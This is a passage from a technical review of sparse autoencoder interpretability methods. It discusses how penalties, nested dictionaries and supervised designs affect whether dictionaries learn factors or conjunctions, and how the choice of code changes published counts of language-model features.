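Weight decomposition replaces the SAE. Other methods keep the SAE but change its loss, its structure or how researchers choose between dictionaries, to reduce the benefit of combining factors. Most of them use only the activation vectors, so they can't be used to check what later layers read.

### Penalising similar directions

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till proposed penalising similarity between dictionary directions, for example by summing the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs. Suppose the six directions for three colours and three shapes are perpendicular. The sum is then zero for a dictionary of factors. In a dictionary of conjunctions, "red square" has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the four other latents that share its colour or shape. The dictionary has 18 such pairs, so the sum is 9. With a high enough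 weight, this penalty outweighs the benefit of activating one latent instead of two.

The penalty has to apply to the decoder. A commenter pointed out that the encoder weights of the three latents, one for each feature alone and one for both together, are already orthogonal or opposite. Till agreed but replied that the latents' decoder directions would not be orthogonal.

The penalty didn't help in the experiment with two colours and two shapes, because the four factor directions form a cross and the four diagonals form the same cross turned by 45 degrees. The similarities within the two dictionaries are identical, so no penalty based on them can favour the factors. This tie depends on each factor having two opposite values. If three colours are 120 degrees apart in one plane and three shapes are 120 degrees apart in another, the penalty favours the factors again, because "red square" and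 "red circle" have a similarity of 0.25, while "red" and "square" have a similarity of 0.

Early trials in the comments on Till's post were more encouraging. One reader found that the directions in a public SAE for GPT-2 Small were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, so there was similarity for a penalty to reduce. Another reader trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score was 0.846 at an L0 of about 17 without a penalty, and 0.828 at an L0 of about 18 with a penalty on both average and nearest-neighbour similarity. This loss of reconstruction was small. Till had suggested that a large one would be evidence against assuming that the model's features are orthogonal. However, the trial didn't establish whether any combined latents had separated into their parts.

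Comparing all pairs becomes expensive in large dictionaries, since 65,536 latents form over two billion pairs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, avoided this by dividing the latents at random into groups of 8,192 at each training step. Their penalty uses only each latent's most similar neighbour in its group:

penalty = average over i of (largest cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) in the group)²

Any two latents share a group about once in eight steps, so over a long training run the penalty can act on every pair.

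The team trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with otherwise identical BatchTopK SAEs. At an L0 of 70, the new SAEs had a 65% lower absorption rate and only slightly lower explained variance. A meta-SAE explained 15% less of the variance in their dictionary directions, which the team interpreted as less composition. In one example, a BatchTopK latent that fired only on the word "Queen" was almost exactly the sum of two of the new latents, one for that word and one for royal titles.

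The drop in composition is weaker evidence than it seems. Directions that are further apart are harder to rebuild from shared parts, whether or not they are factors, so the meta-SAE measures something close to what the penalty directly changes. Also, 9% of the new latents had a similarity below 0.2 to every BatchTopK latent, while 1.5% of the BatchTopK latents had a similarity that low to every new latent. We estimate that a random direction would usually have similarities this low too. But the new latents were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents, so they are unlikely to be mostly noise.

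*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a variant with a penalty that pushes each latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction. Six perpendicular factor directions can satisfy this exactly, while nine conjunction latents can't because their decoder directions span only five dimensions. In practice, the penalty greatly reduced the number of latents that never fired, but that doesn't show that the remaining latents were factors.

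### Penalising latents that decompose

A penalty on pairs can miss a latent with many parts. A latent that combines eight perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of only 0.35 to each. In *MetaSAEs*, Matthew Levinson instead penalises latents that a meta-SAE can rebuild, and trains the meta-SAE alongside the main one. The main SAE's loss is

SAE loss + λ₂ × average over i of exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

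where d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction dᵢ. The exponential equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and falls as the error grows, at a rate set by σ². Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE. The main SAE moves its directions away from their reconstructions, and the meta-SAE then adapts to the new directions.

Levinson tested this on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large. The main SAE had 20,480 latents and the meta-SAE had 1,800, so the meta-SAE had to find parts that many latents shared. The best of nine settings was λ₂ = 0.3 and σ² = 1. Compared with an SAE trained alone:

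- The average strength of the correlations between latents' firing fell by 7.5%.
- The average score for automated interpretability rose from 0.230 to 0.248, although only 51.6% of matched latents improved.
- Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Substituting the reconstructions for the real activations raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone.

Training the two SAEs together without the penalty had no systematic effect, so the penalty seems to be responsible. Raising λ₂ to 1 made the correlations stronger instead of weaker. On Gemma 2 9B, the same best setting raised the interpretability score by 8.6%, but the changes in correlation were small and mixed. Levinson had not trained those SAEs to convergence.

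Weaker correlations don't necessarily mean that a dictionary has found factors. We calculated the same measure for the nine coloured shapes. Two colours never occur together, and neither do two shapes, so each of these pairs has a correlation of −0.5. A colour and a shape have a correlation of zero. The average strength over all pairs of factor latents is 0.2. Every pair of conjunctions has a correlation of −0.125, so their average strength is 0.125, which makes them look better than the factors on this measure.

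Levinson's examples raise a similar doubt. The ordinary SAE for Gemma had one latent for both the food and browser senses of "cookies", and the new method produced a separate latent for each. In GPT-2, it separated "too" meaning "excessively" from "too" meaning "also". Separating senses is useful if the model treats them as unrelated. But a latent for "cookies" in texts about browsers could also be a conjunction of a word and a topic, like the latents for "the" in physics writing. To recover factors, training would have to replace such latents with one for the word and another for the topic. These examples mostly show the opposite change, from one latent for a word to several.

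### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction task. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Each includes all the latents of the smaller ones and must reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest:

loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all latents)‖²

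If the smallest dictionary has six latents for the nine coloured shapes, six factor latents can rebuild every object, but six conjunction latents can't, because activations can't be negative. There is then little benefit in making later latents conjunctions. Using a "red square" latent would reduce the number of active latents only if "red" and "square" turned off, and the smallest dictionary couldn't reconstruct the object without them.

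The argument fails if the smallest dictionary is large enough to hold the conjunctions. In the team's main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest dictionary had 2,048 of the 65,536 latents, which is too few for every combination in ordinary text but enough for many common ones. Korznikov and colleagues also point to feature hedging, in which the small inner dictionaries merge correlated features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* warns that latents at any level can remain redundant or composed.

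At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, and explained nearly as much of the variance (70% versus 72%). In a separate comparison of dictionaries with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK ones. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

Korznikov and colleagues compared all three designs on layer 20 of two models, with an L0 of 70:

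| Model | Dictionary | Activation variance explained | Variance in directions explained by a meta-SAE | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

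The nested dictionaries do best on absorption, and the orthogonality penalty costs less reconstruction. They are nearly equal on the meta-SAE measure.

Tests with known features provide less evidence about conjunctions. Bussmann and colleagues showed that a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features of a synthetic hierarchy, whereas an ordinary SAE absorbed the parents into their children. That data had no independent factors like colour and shape. They also tested the SAEs on models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers can define board features in advance. Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage there, and at high L0 they did somewhat worse on chess. Bussmann and colleagues thought this might be because the chess model is only 512 neurons wide.

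### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a new way to choose between trained dictionaries, rather than a change to the loss. Researchers first set the largest reconstruction error they will accept and train SAEs of various sizes and sparsities that stay within it. They then round the activations as coarsely as that limit allows, calculate how many bits each dictionary needs, and choose the one that needs the fewest. Ayonrinde and colleagues used this method to select the dictionary of pen strokes for handwritten digits, where about five bits per active latent were enough.

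The method can only select from the dictionaries that training produces, so if all of them contain conjunctions, the one it selects will too. It can also favour a latent for a common pair that the network doesn't use as a unit. Training many SAEs also takes a lot of compute, so the team suggested adding description length to the loss in future work.

They also showed that minimising description length can keep a general latent where maximising sparsity would split it. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and a quarter of those mention a bird. With separate latents for birds and for other animals, L0 averages 0.20 and the description takes 0.896 bits. With an "animal" latent for all animals and a "bird" latent described only when "animal" is on, L0 rises to 0.25 but the description falls to 0.884 bits. This saving requires a hierarchy, so it doesn't help separate colour from shape.

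### Fixing the concepts in advance

Researchers who already know which factors they want can assign latents to them before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image system, in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026). They wrote about 1,500 prompts combining attributes such as hair colour, eye colour, pose and setting. They then trained the dictionary on the prompt embeddings, each a list of about 1.3 million numbers that represents one prompt inside the system.

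Each attribute has a block of ten numbers. The block is zero for prompts without the attribute and has the same learned values for every prompt with it. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reconstruct the embeddings, with no encoder or sparsity penalty. Conjunctions have no blocks of their own, and the loss does not reward them.

Because a block's values never vary, each attribute always adds the same vector to the reconstruction. The method is therefore equivalent to fitting an additive formula with one vector per attribute, like the one for the factored red square. The team suggested that larger blocks might separate attributes more finely, but by this argument, increasing the block size couldn't improve the fit to the embeddings.

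To test new combinations, the team started with prompts for characters with brown hair and blue eyes, in settings where the training prompts had no blond characters with blue eyes. They replaced the brown-hair block with the blond one and generated images from the edited embeddings. They inspected more than 50 images by eye, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them.

This is good evidence that the vector for hair colour works in combinations absent from training. The team acknowledged that hair colour may be an easy case, and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. They tested only prompt embeddings, and the method can't discover an attribute that isn't on the list.

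### What each design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that no SAE is a neutral way to discover concepts. Each encoder restricts the shape of the region in activation space where a latent can fire, so it works best for concepts that occupy regions of that shape. In a standard ReLU SAE, a latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that a linear readout can separate. A TopK SAE, which activates the same number of latents for every input, suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

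They tested this on clusters of synthetic points, with each cluster representing a concept. ReLU SAEs had latents that matched a linearly separable cluster perfectly (F1 score of 1), but no latent scored above 0.5 on a cluster that wasn't linearly separable. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when they had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

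The team then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which compares each input with a set of learned prototypes by distance. It matched both kinds of cluster perfectly, but it has its own assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. Its training penalty is smallest when the prototypes lie on the data. For our nine coloured shapes, that means one prototype per object, so we would expect SpaDE to favour conjunctions. The study focused on mutually exclusive concepts, for which this isn't a problem.

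Hindupur and colleagues compare their result to earlier work on disentanglement, the attempt to learn separate factors from data. That work found that a method succeeds only if its assumptions match the structure of the data. A dictionary built to find factors may therefore contain factors even where the network uses conjunctions, which is the main objection to the remedies in this section.

Suppose a network represents the nine coloured shapes with nine perpendicular vectors of equal length. A supervised dictionary with blocks only for colours and shapes would still learn a vector for each of the three colours and three shapes. All six vectors would have clear names, but together they would explain only half of the variation between the objects.

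An orthogonality penalty wouldn't cause this mistake, because nine perpendicular conjunctions don't overlap. It could be a problem when a network uses overlapping features. In Bushnaq's imagined model, which has a thousand animal directions in 50 dimensions, the penalty would discourage latents for animals even though some circuits read them. Levinson also warns that a strong penalty on decomposable latents forces directions apart when their shared structure is real.

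### Comparing dictionaries on new tests

Researchers can answer this objection by training dictionaries with different assumptions and comparing them on tests that none of them was trained to pass. They can then judge a dictionary by its results on those tests instead of by how they trained it.

One such test is to predict the vector for a combination left out of training. A supervised dictionary trained on red squares, red circles and blue squares predicts the vector for a blue circle, and the prediction is exact if the code is factored. If the four vectors are instead perpendicular and of length one, the squared error is 4, compared with 1 for predicting a vector of zeros. A dictionary that wrongly assumes factors therefore fails this test badly, even if its latents look clear.

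Researchers can also compare dictionaries across sizes and training sets. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* predicts that if a model has a definite set of features, larger SAEs will recover a growing set of stable ones, and SAEs trained on different data will share some. Experiments on embedding models supported both predictions. Conjunction latents should be less stable when the training sets differ in which combinations are common. But SAEs that share a built-in assumption could agree because of it, so comparing SAEs with different designs is more informative.

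Causal tests also involve the rest of the network, and Korznikov and colleagues ran several from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. In one, researchers remove latents for an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to identify professions. Matryoshka SAEs did best, followed by OrtSAE and then BatchTopK. Another test, RAVEL, measures whether one attribute of something, such as a city, can be changed without changing its other attributes. This is close to changing the colour of a red square while keeping its shape. The three designs scored about equally on RAVEL, so the remedies' advantage on meta-SAE measures didn't lead to better control of separate attributes.

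In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with orthogonality penalties of different strengths. They inserted it in the middle of the model so that all information passed through it, then fine-tuned the model around it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly with the strength of the penalty. They then intervened while the model solved problems, replacing latents for first names with other latents. In one example, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" turned the character in a problem about writing letters into Aquaman, and the model still reached the correct answer of 624 pages. They found that the penalty made such swaps more isolated.

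This shows that a model can work well with nearly perpendicular latents that researchers can change separately. It doesn't show that the original model used those latents, because Miller and colleagues retrained it to work with the dictionary. To compare accounts of an existing network, researchers would have to leave its weights unchanged.

The choice of test can also favour factors. People chose categories such as gender, profession and the attributes of a city, and a dictionary with a separate latent for each has an advantage on tests of these categories even if the network also uses some of their combinations. A fairer comparison would include outputs that depend on a particular combination, such as a response to red squares but not to red circles or blue squares, and check which dictionary better predicts the effect of removing its latents.

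## How the choice of code changes the number of features

If a network represents a red square by adding a vector for "red" to a vector for "square", a researcher who counts "red square" as a feature is counting a combination of parts. Counting combinations makes little difference to the total when there are only a few colours and shapes, but it can change the total a hundredfold for the words and topics of ordinary text. The choice also affects whether the network seems to have more features than dimensions.

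### Latents, values and dimensions

"The number of features" can refer to at least three quantities. The first is the number of latents in a dictionary. As Shi and colleagues point out, researchers choose this number, so it doesn't measure how many features the network has. The second is the number of factor values, such as red, blue and square. The third is the number of independent dimensions in which the activation vectors vary around their average.

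We can compare these counts for the nine coloured shapes and for a text example, in which a layer represents which of 1,000 tokens it is processing and which of 100 contexts the token appears in, such as physics or cookery:

| Quantity | Three colours, three shapes | 1,000 tokens, 100 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, one per combination | 9 | 100,000 |
| Latents, one per value | 6 | 1,100 |
| Factor values | 6 | 1,100 |
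| Dimensions of variation, factored code | 4 | 1,098 |
| Dimensions of variation, unrelated vector for each combination | 8 | 99,999 |

The last two rows assume that the layer has enough dimensions to do without superposition.

Only the first two rows depend on the dictionary. Replacing six factor latents with nine conjunction latents does not change the activation vectors, so they still vary in four dimensions. This is why counting dimensions could distinguish a factored code from a joint one in the transformer with five hidden factors, where the predicted counts were 10 for the factored code and 242 for the joint code. But the number of dimensions can never exceed the layer's width, so it undercounts the features if the layer uses superposition.

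### More features than dimensions

Suppose the three colours point 120 degrees apart in one plane, and the three shapes point 120 degrees apart in a separate plane. The nine combinations then have nine different directions in four dimensions, so anyone who counts nine features would conclude that the layer uses superposition.

A measure of overlap from Elhage and colleagues supports the same conclusion. To compute it, we project every other feature onto one feature's direction, square each projection, and add the squares. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate that direction as strongly as the feature itself. For "red square", we calculate a total of 1.25.

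Counting the six values instead reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. There are still more values than dimensions, and "red" has a total overlap of 0.5 with the other two colours. The overlap disappears only if we count colour as one two-dimensional feature and shape as another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) allows for such features in its definition of superposition, which occurs when the features' dimensions add up to more than the layer has. Here they add up to four, the same number as the layer has, so it needs no superposition.

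One reason to count colour as a single feature is that each object has only one colour, so the overlap between colours does no harm.

In the text example, counting the 100,000 latents as features gives about 24 features per dimension in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, but the 1,100 values fit in that layer without superposition. GPT-2 Small's layers have only 768 dimensions, so even the values would need superposition there, but with 1.4 features per dimension instead of 130.

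A factored code doesn't rule out superposition. Language models typically have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, so if token identity is one of the factors, its values alone can outnumber the model's dimensions.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many features a layer can hold if a linear probe must read each one with only a small error. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for m features, of which at most k are active at once. They also proved that the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, so the first result can't be improved much. With nonlinear readouts, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough.

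These formulas depend on the total number of features only through its logarithm. For a fixed k, going from a million features to a billion raises k² log m by only 50%. So we can't tell from a layer's width which count is right, because both could fit. Adler and Shavit's limit on computing features is tighter. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, n²/log n is between one and two million, but the constant that multiplies it is unknown.

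### Growth without new features

A dictionary can keep growing without describing anything new in the network. In the text example, 1,100 latents can describe every token in every context, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can replace the latent for one token with 100 latents, one for that token in each context. This adds 99 latents and reduces the number active from two to one whenever the token occurs. A dictionary with 16,384 latents could split 154 tokens this way, and one with 65,536 could split 650.

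All of these latents would fire on something recognisable, and none would duplicate another. The number of latents would stop growing only at 100,000, when every combination had its own. A third factor with ten values, such as writing style, would raise that limit to a million, while the number of values would rise only from 1,100 to 1,110. In real text, the limit is the number of combinations that occur in the training data, so collecting more text can raise it.

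Splitting inflates the count much less when the features form a hierarchy. "Pet", "cat" and "dog" are three features but form only two combinations, since cats and dogs are always pets. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a San Francisco latent in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. It splits into two latents in a dictionary four times as large, and into eleven in one 32 times as large. If the new latents are for particular places in the city, they may reflect real detail even if their directions share a San Francisco component. The hundred or so latents that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" are more suspect, because they seem to combine the token with a context.

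Researchers can test for this kind of inflation by checking whether general latents survive as the dictionary grows. If conjunctions completely replaced factors, a large dictionary would have no latent that represents a token regardless of context. Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models this way, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary.

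They counted two directions as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7. A conjunction of two perpendicular factors has a similarity of 0.707 to each, so "red" could have matched "red square". But they also compared when the latents fired, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. We calculate that "red" and "red square" would have a correlation of only 0.5, and that a token and the same token in one of 100 equally common contexts would have a correlation of about 0.1. By this stricter measure, 60% and 66% of the latents still had matches in every larger dictionary.

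The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, plus many more narrow ones. This is good evidence that conjunctions hadn't replaced most of the broad latents. The narrow latents still may not be separate features of the models, since a dictionary can contain a latent for "red" and another for "red square".

Sparsity also seems to matter. For some first letters, Peng and colleagues found that the general latent faded in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest ones. For words starting with "a", the latent no longer faded when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. They tested only embedding models, which summarise a whole text in one vector, so the result may not hold for the layers of a model that predicts text.

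### Correcting for redundant latents

If some new latents only repeat information from a smaller dictionary, we could leave them out of the total. The stitching experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* suggest a way to do this, by separating novel latents from ones that reconstruct what a smaller dictionary already covers. For GPT-2, adding the 657 novel latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to the 768 in a dictionary half its size gives a total of 1,425. This is only 7% fewer than the larger dictionary's count, and a researcher could repeat the correction at each doubling. The novel latents seem to add information, since the smaller dictionary's error tends to rise more than the larger one's when they are active.

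The correction narrowly works for colours and shapes. Conjunctions of two perpendicular factors are just above the similarity threshold of 0.7, so none of the nine counts as novel and the total stays at six. Conjunctions of three factors are below the threshold. If we add a third factor with three values, such as size, the smaller dictionary has nine latents and all 27 conjunctions in the larger one count as novel, so the total is 36 instead of 9.

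A lower threshold would fix this example. At 0.4, the value used for the Gemma dictionaries, even a combination of six perpendicular directions counts as redundant. But a genuinely new feature also counts as redundant if its direction happens to overlap with an old one.

The correction also can't detect a conjunction whose parts are missing from the smaller dictionary. If that dictionary has no latent for "green" or "triangle", then "green triangle" counts as novel and adds one to the total, although it contains two values. To find such cases, a researcher has to try to decompose the novel latents, for example with a meta-SAE. A meta-SAE doesn't give a total either, because researchers also choose how many parts it can have.

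### Features that vary continuously

We can count a factor's values only if it has a definite number of them. Hue, temperature and time of day vary continuously, so we could divide each into as many values as we like. A network might represent hue as a circle in a plane, using two dimensions for one factor. A dictionary can cover that circle with any number of latents, each representing a short arc.

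Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what such features would do to the relation between dictionary size and the number of features found. In their model, training divides a fixed number of latents among the features so as to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs in which feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents for it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it occurs. A feature that is either on or off needs one latent, and further latents don't help. If all features are like this, a dictionary with N latents represents the N most common ones. For a continuous feature, each additional latent can lower the loss further, so a common continuous feature may get thousands of latents before a rare feature gets its first.

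The number of features found depends on how quickly feature frequency and loss fall. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss for each feature is proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows more slowly, as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features.

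In one simulation, the most common feature was continuous and all the others were on or off. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents were used for the continuous feature.

It isn't clear whether real dictionaries behave this way. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial shapes and found that high-dimensional hollow spheres could occupy at least 10,000 latents. But when the strength of the feature also varied, which they consider more realistic, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, so a circle, which spans two dimensions, would take only about four. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they also found few of the nearly parallel directions that we would expect if many latents covered one low-dimensional shape.

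They estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the Gemma latents fired, but this seems to be a mistake. Under their formula, the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative, and the number of features found would then grow as fast as the dictionary size. They also warn that latents may not correspond to features, in which case the latents' firing rates are weak evidence about α.

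The model assumes that each latent responds to a single feature, which excludes conjunctions. But the same competition can arise with conjunctions, because splitting a common token by context also lowers the loss gradually and may lower it more than adding a latent for a rare feature.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for continuous features in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They found curved arrangements of activation vectors for features such as ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. Moving the activations along these curves changed the model's outputs smoothly. They then trained five kinds of SAE and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each curve.

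Ideally, a curve in a three-dimensional space would need about three latents, the same ones at every point, but reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions. The dictionaries spread each curve over many latents that covered overlapping stretches, which the researchers call dilution. Counting latents would therefore overstate the number of such features, although the study doesn't estimate by how much for a whole dictionary.

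The curve for years shows how different ways of counting features can mix. Most of the SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit of the year, and so recurred every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. A century has ten last digits and ten decades, which makes 20 separate values but 100 combinations. The researchers nevertheless treat the years as one continuous feature.

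Similarity between directions is also a poor guide to which latents belong to one feature. Bhalla and colleagues took the three main latents for each of three continuous features and tried to group them by feature. Direction similarity failed, while measures of which latents fire together worked better. A correction like stitching, which relies on direction similarity, could therefore count parts of one continuous feature as several novel features.

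Peng and colleagues suggest that a curve could instead consist of several ordinary features that tend to be active in related amounts. They found small sets of latents that reproduced the curved arrangements for dates and colours. On that view, a circle of hues contains several features, whereas Bhalla and colleagues would count it as one.

### Published totals

In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had extracted "millions of features" from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These features were latents in dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, and the largest dictionary had 33,554,432 latents. About 65% of those never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. Some of the latents that never fired may represent rare things, since a latent that fires once in a billion tokens has only a 1% chance of firing in a sample of that size.

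Researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same year, and the 2025 transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all its layers. These are among the largest published dictionaries, but their sizes reflect the researchers' choices and computing budgets.

Templeton and colleagues argued that Claude 3 Sonnet has many more features than their largest dictionary. The model could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. For names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a dictionary with N live latents was more likely than not to have a latent for a name that appeared at least about once in N tokens. They concluded that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. If 65% of latents were again silent, the dictionary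 would need nearly three billion in total.

This is an estimate of the dictionary size needed to give a rare concept its own latent, not a total for the model. Templeton and colleagues note that the model can also specify a concept by combining features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The missing boroughs might be such combinations. In the extreme case, three factors with 1,000 values each have only 3,000 values in total but form a billion combinations.

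Peng and colleagues assume that a model has a definite set of additive features, whose number is unknown and probably very large. They suspect that the sparsity penalty for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries was too strong, so that many latents are combinations of features. In their own work, they compared the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models and found about 11,000 latents in each that fired on much the same texts as latents in the other. Lowering the required correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000.

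| Published figure | Date | What it counts | Code it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, 12 million of them live | May 2024 | Dictionary size | Neither, but the L1 penalty favours combinations |
| 16 million latents for GPT-4 | 2024 | Dictionary size | Neither |
| 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | Transcoder size, all layers | Neither |
| About a billion live latents | May 2024 | Dictionary size needed for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens | A separate latent for each concept, including combinations |
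| 11,000 latents shared by two embedding models | October 2026 | Latents that fire on similar texts | Factored, with features that add up |

Only the last figure doesn't simply follow from a chosen dictionary size or from how rare a concept is. A latent found in both models is less likely to be an accident of training. But both dictionaries came from the same collection of texts, so a combination common in those texts could appear in both.
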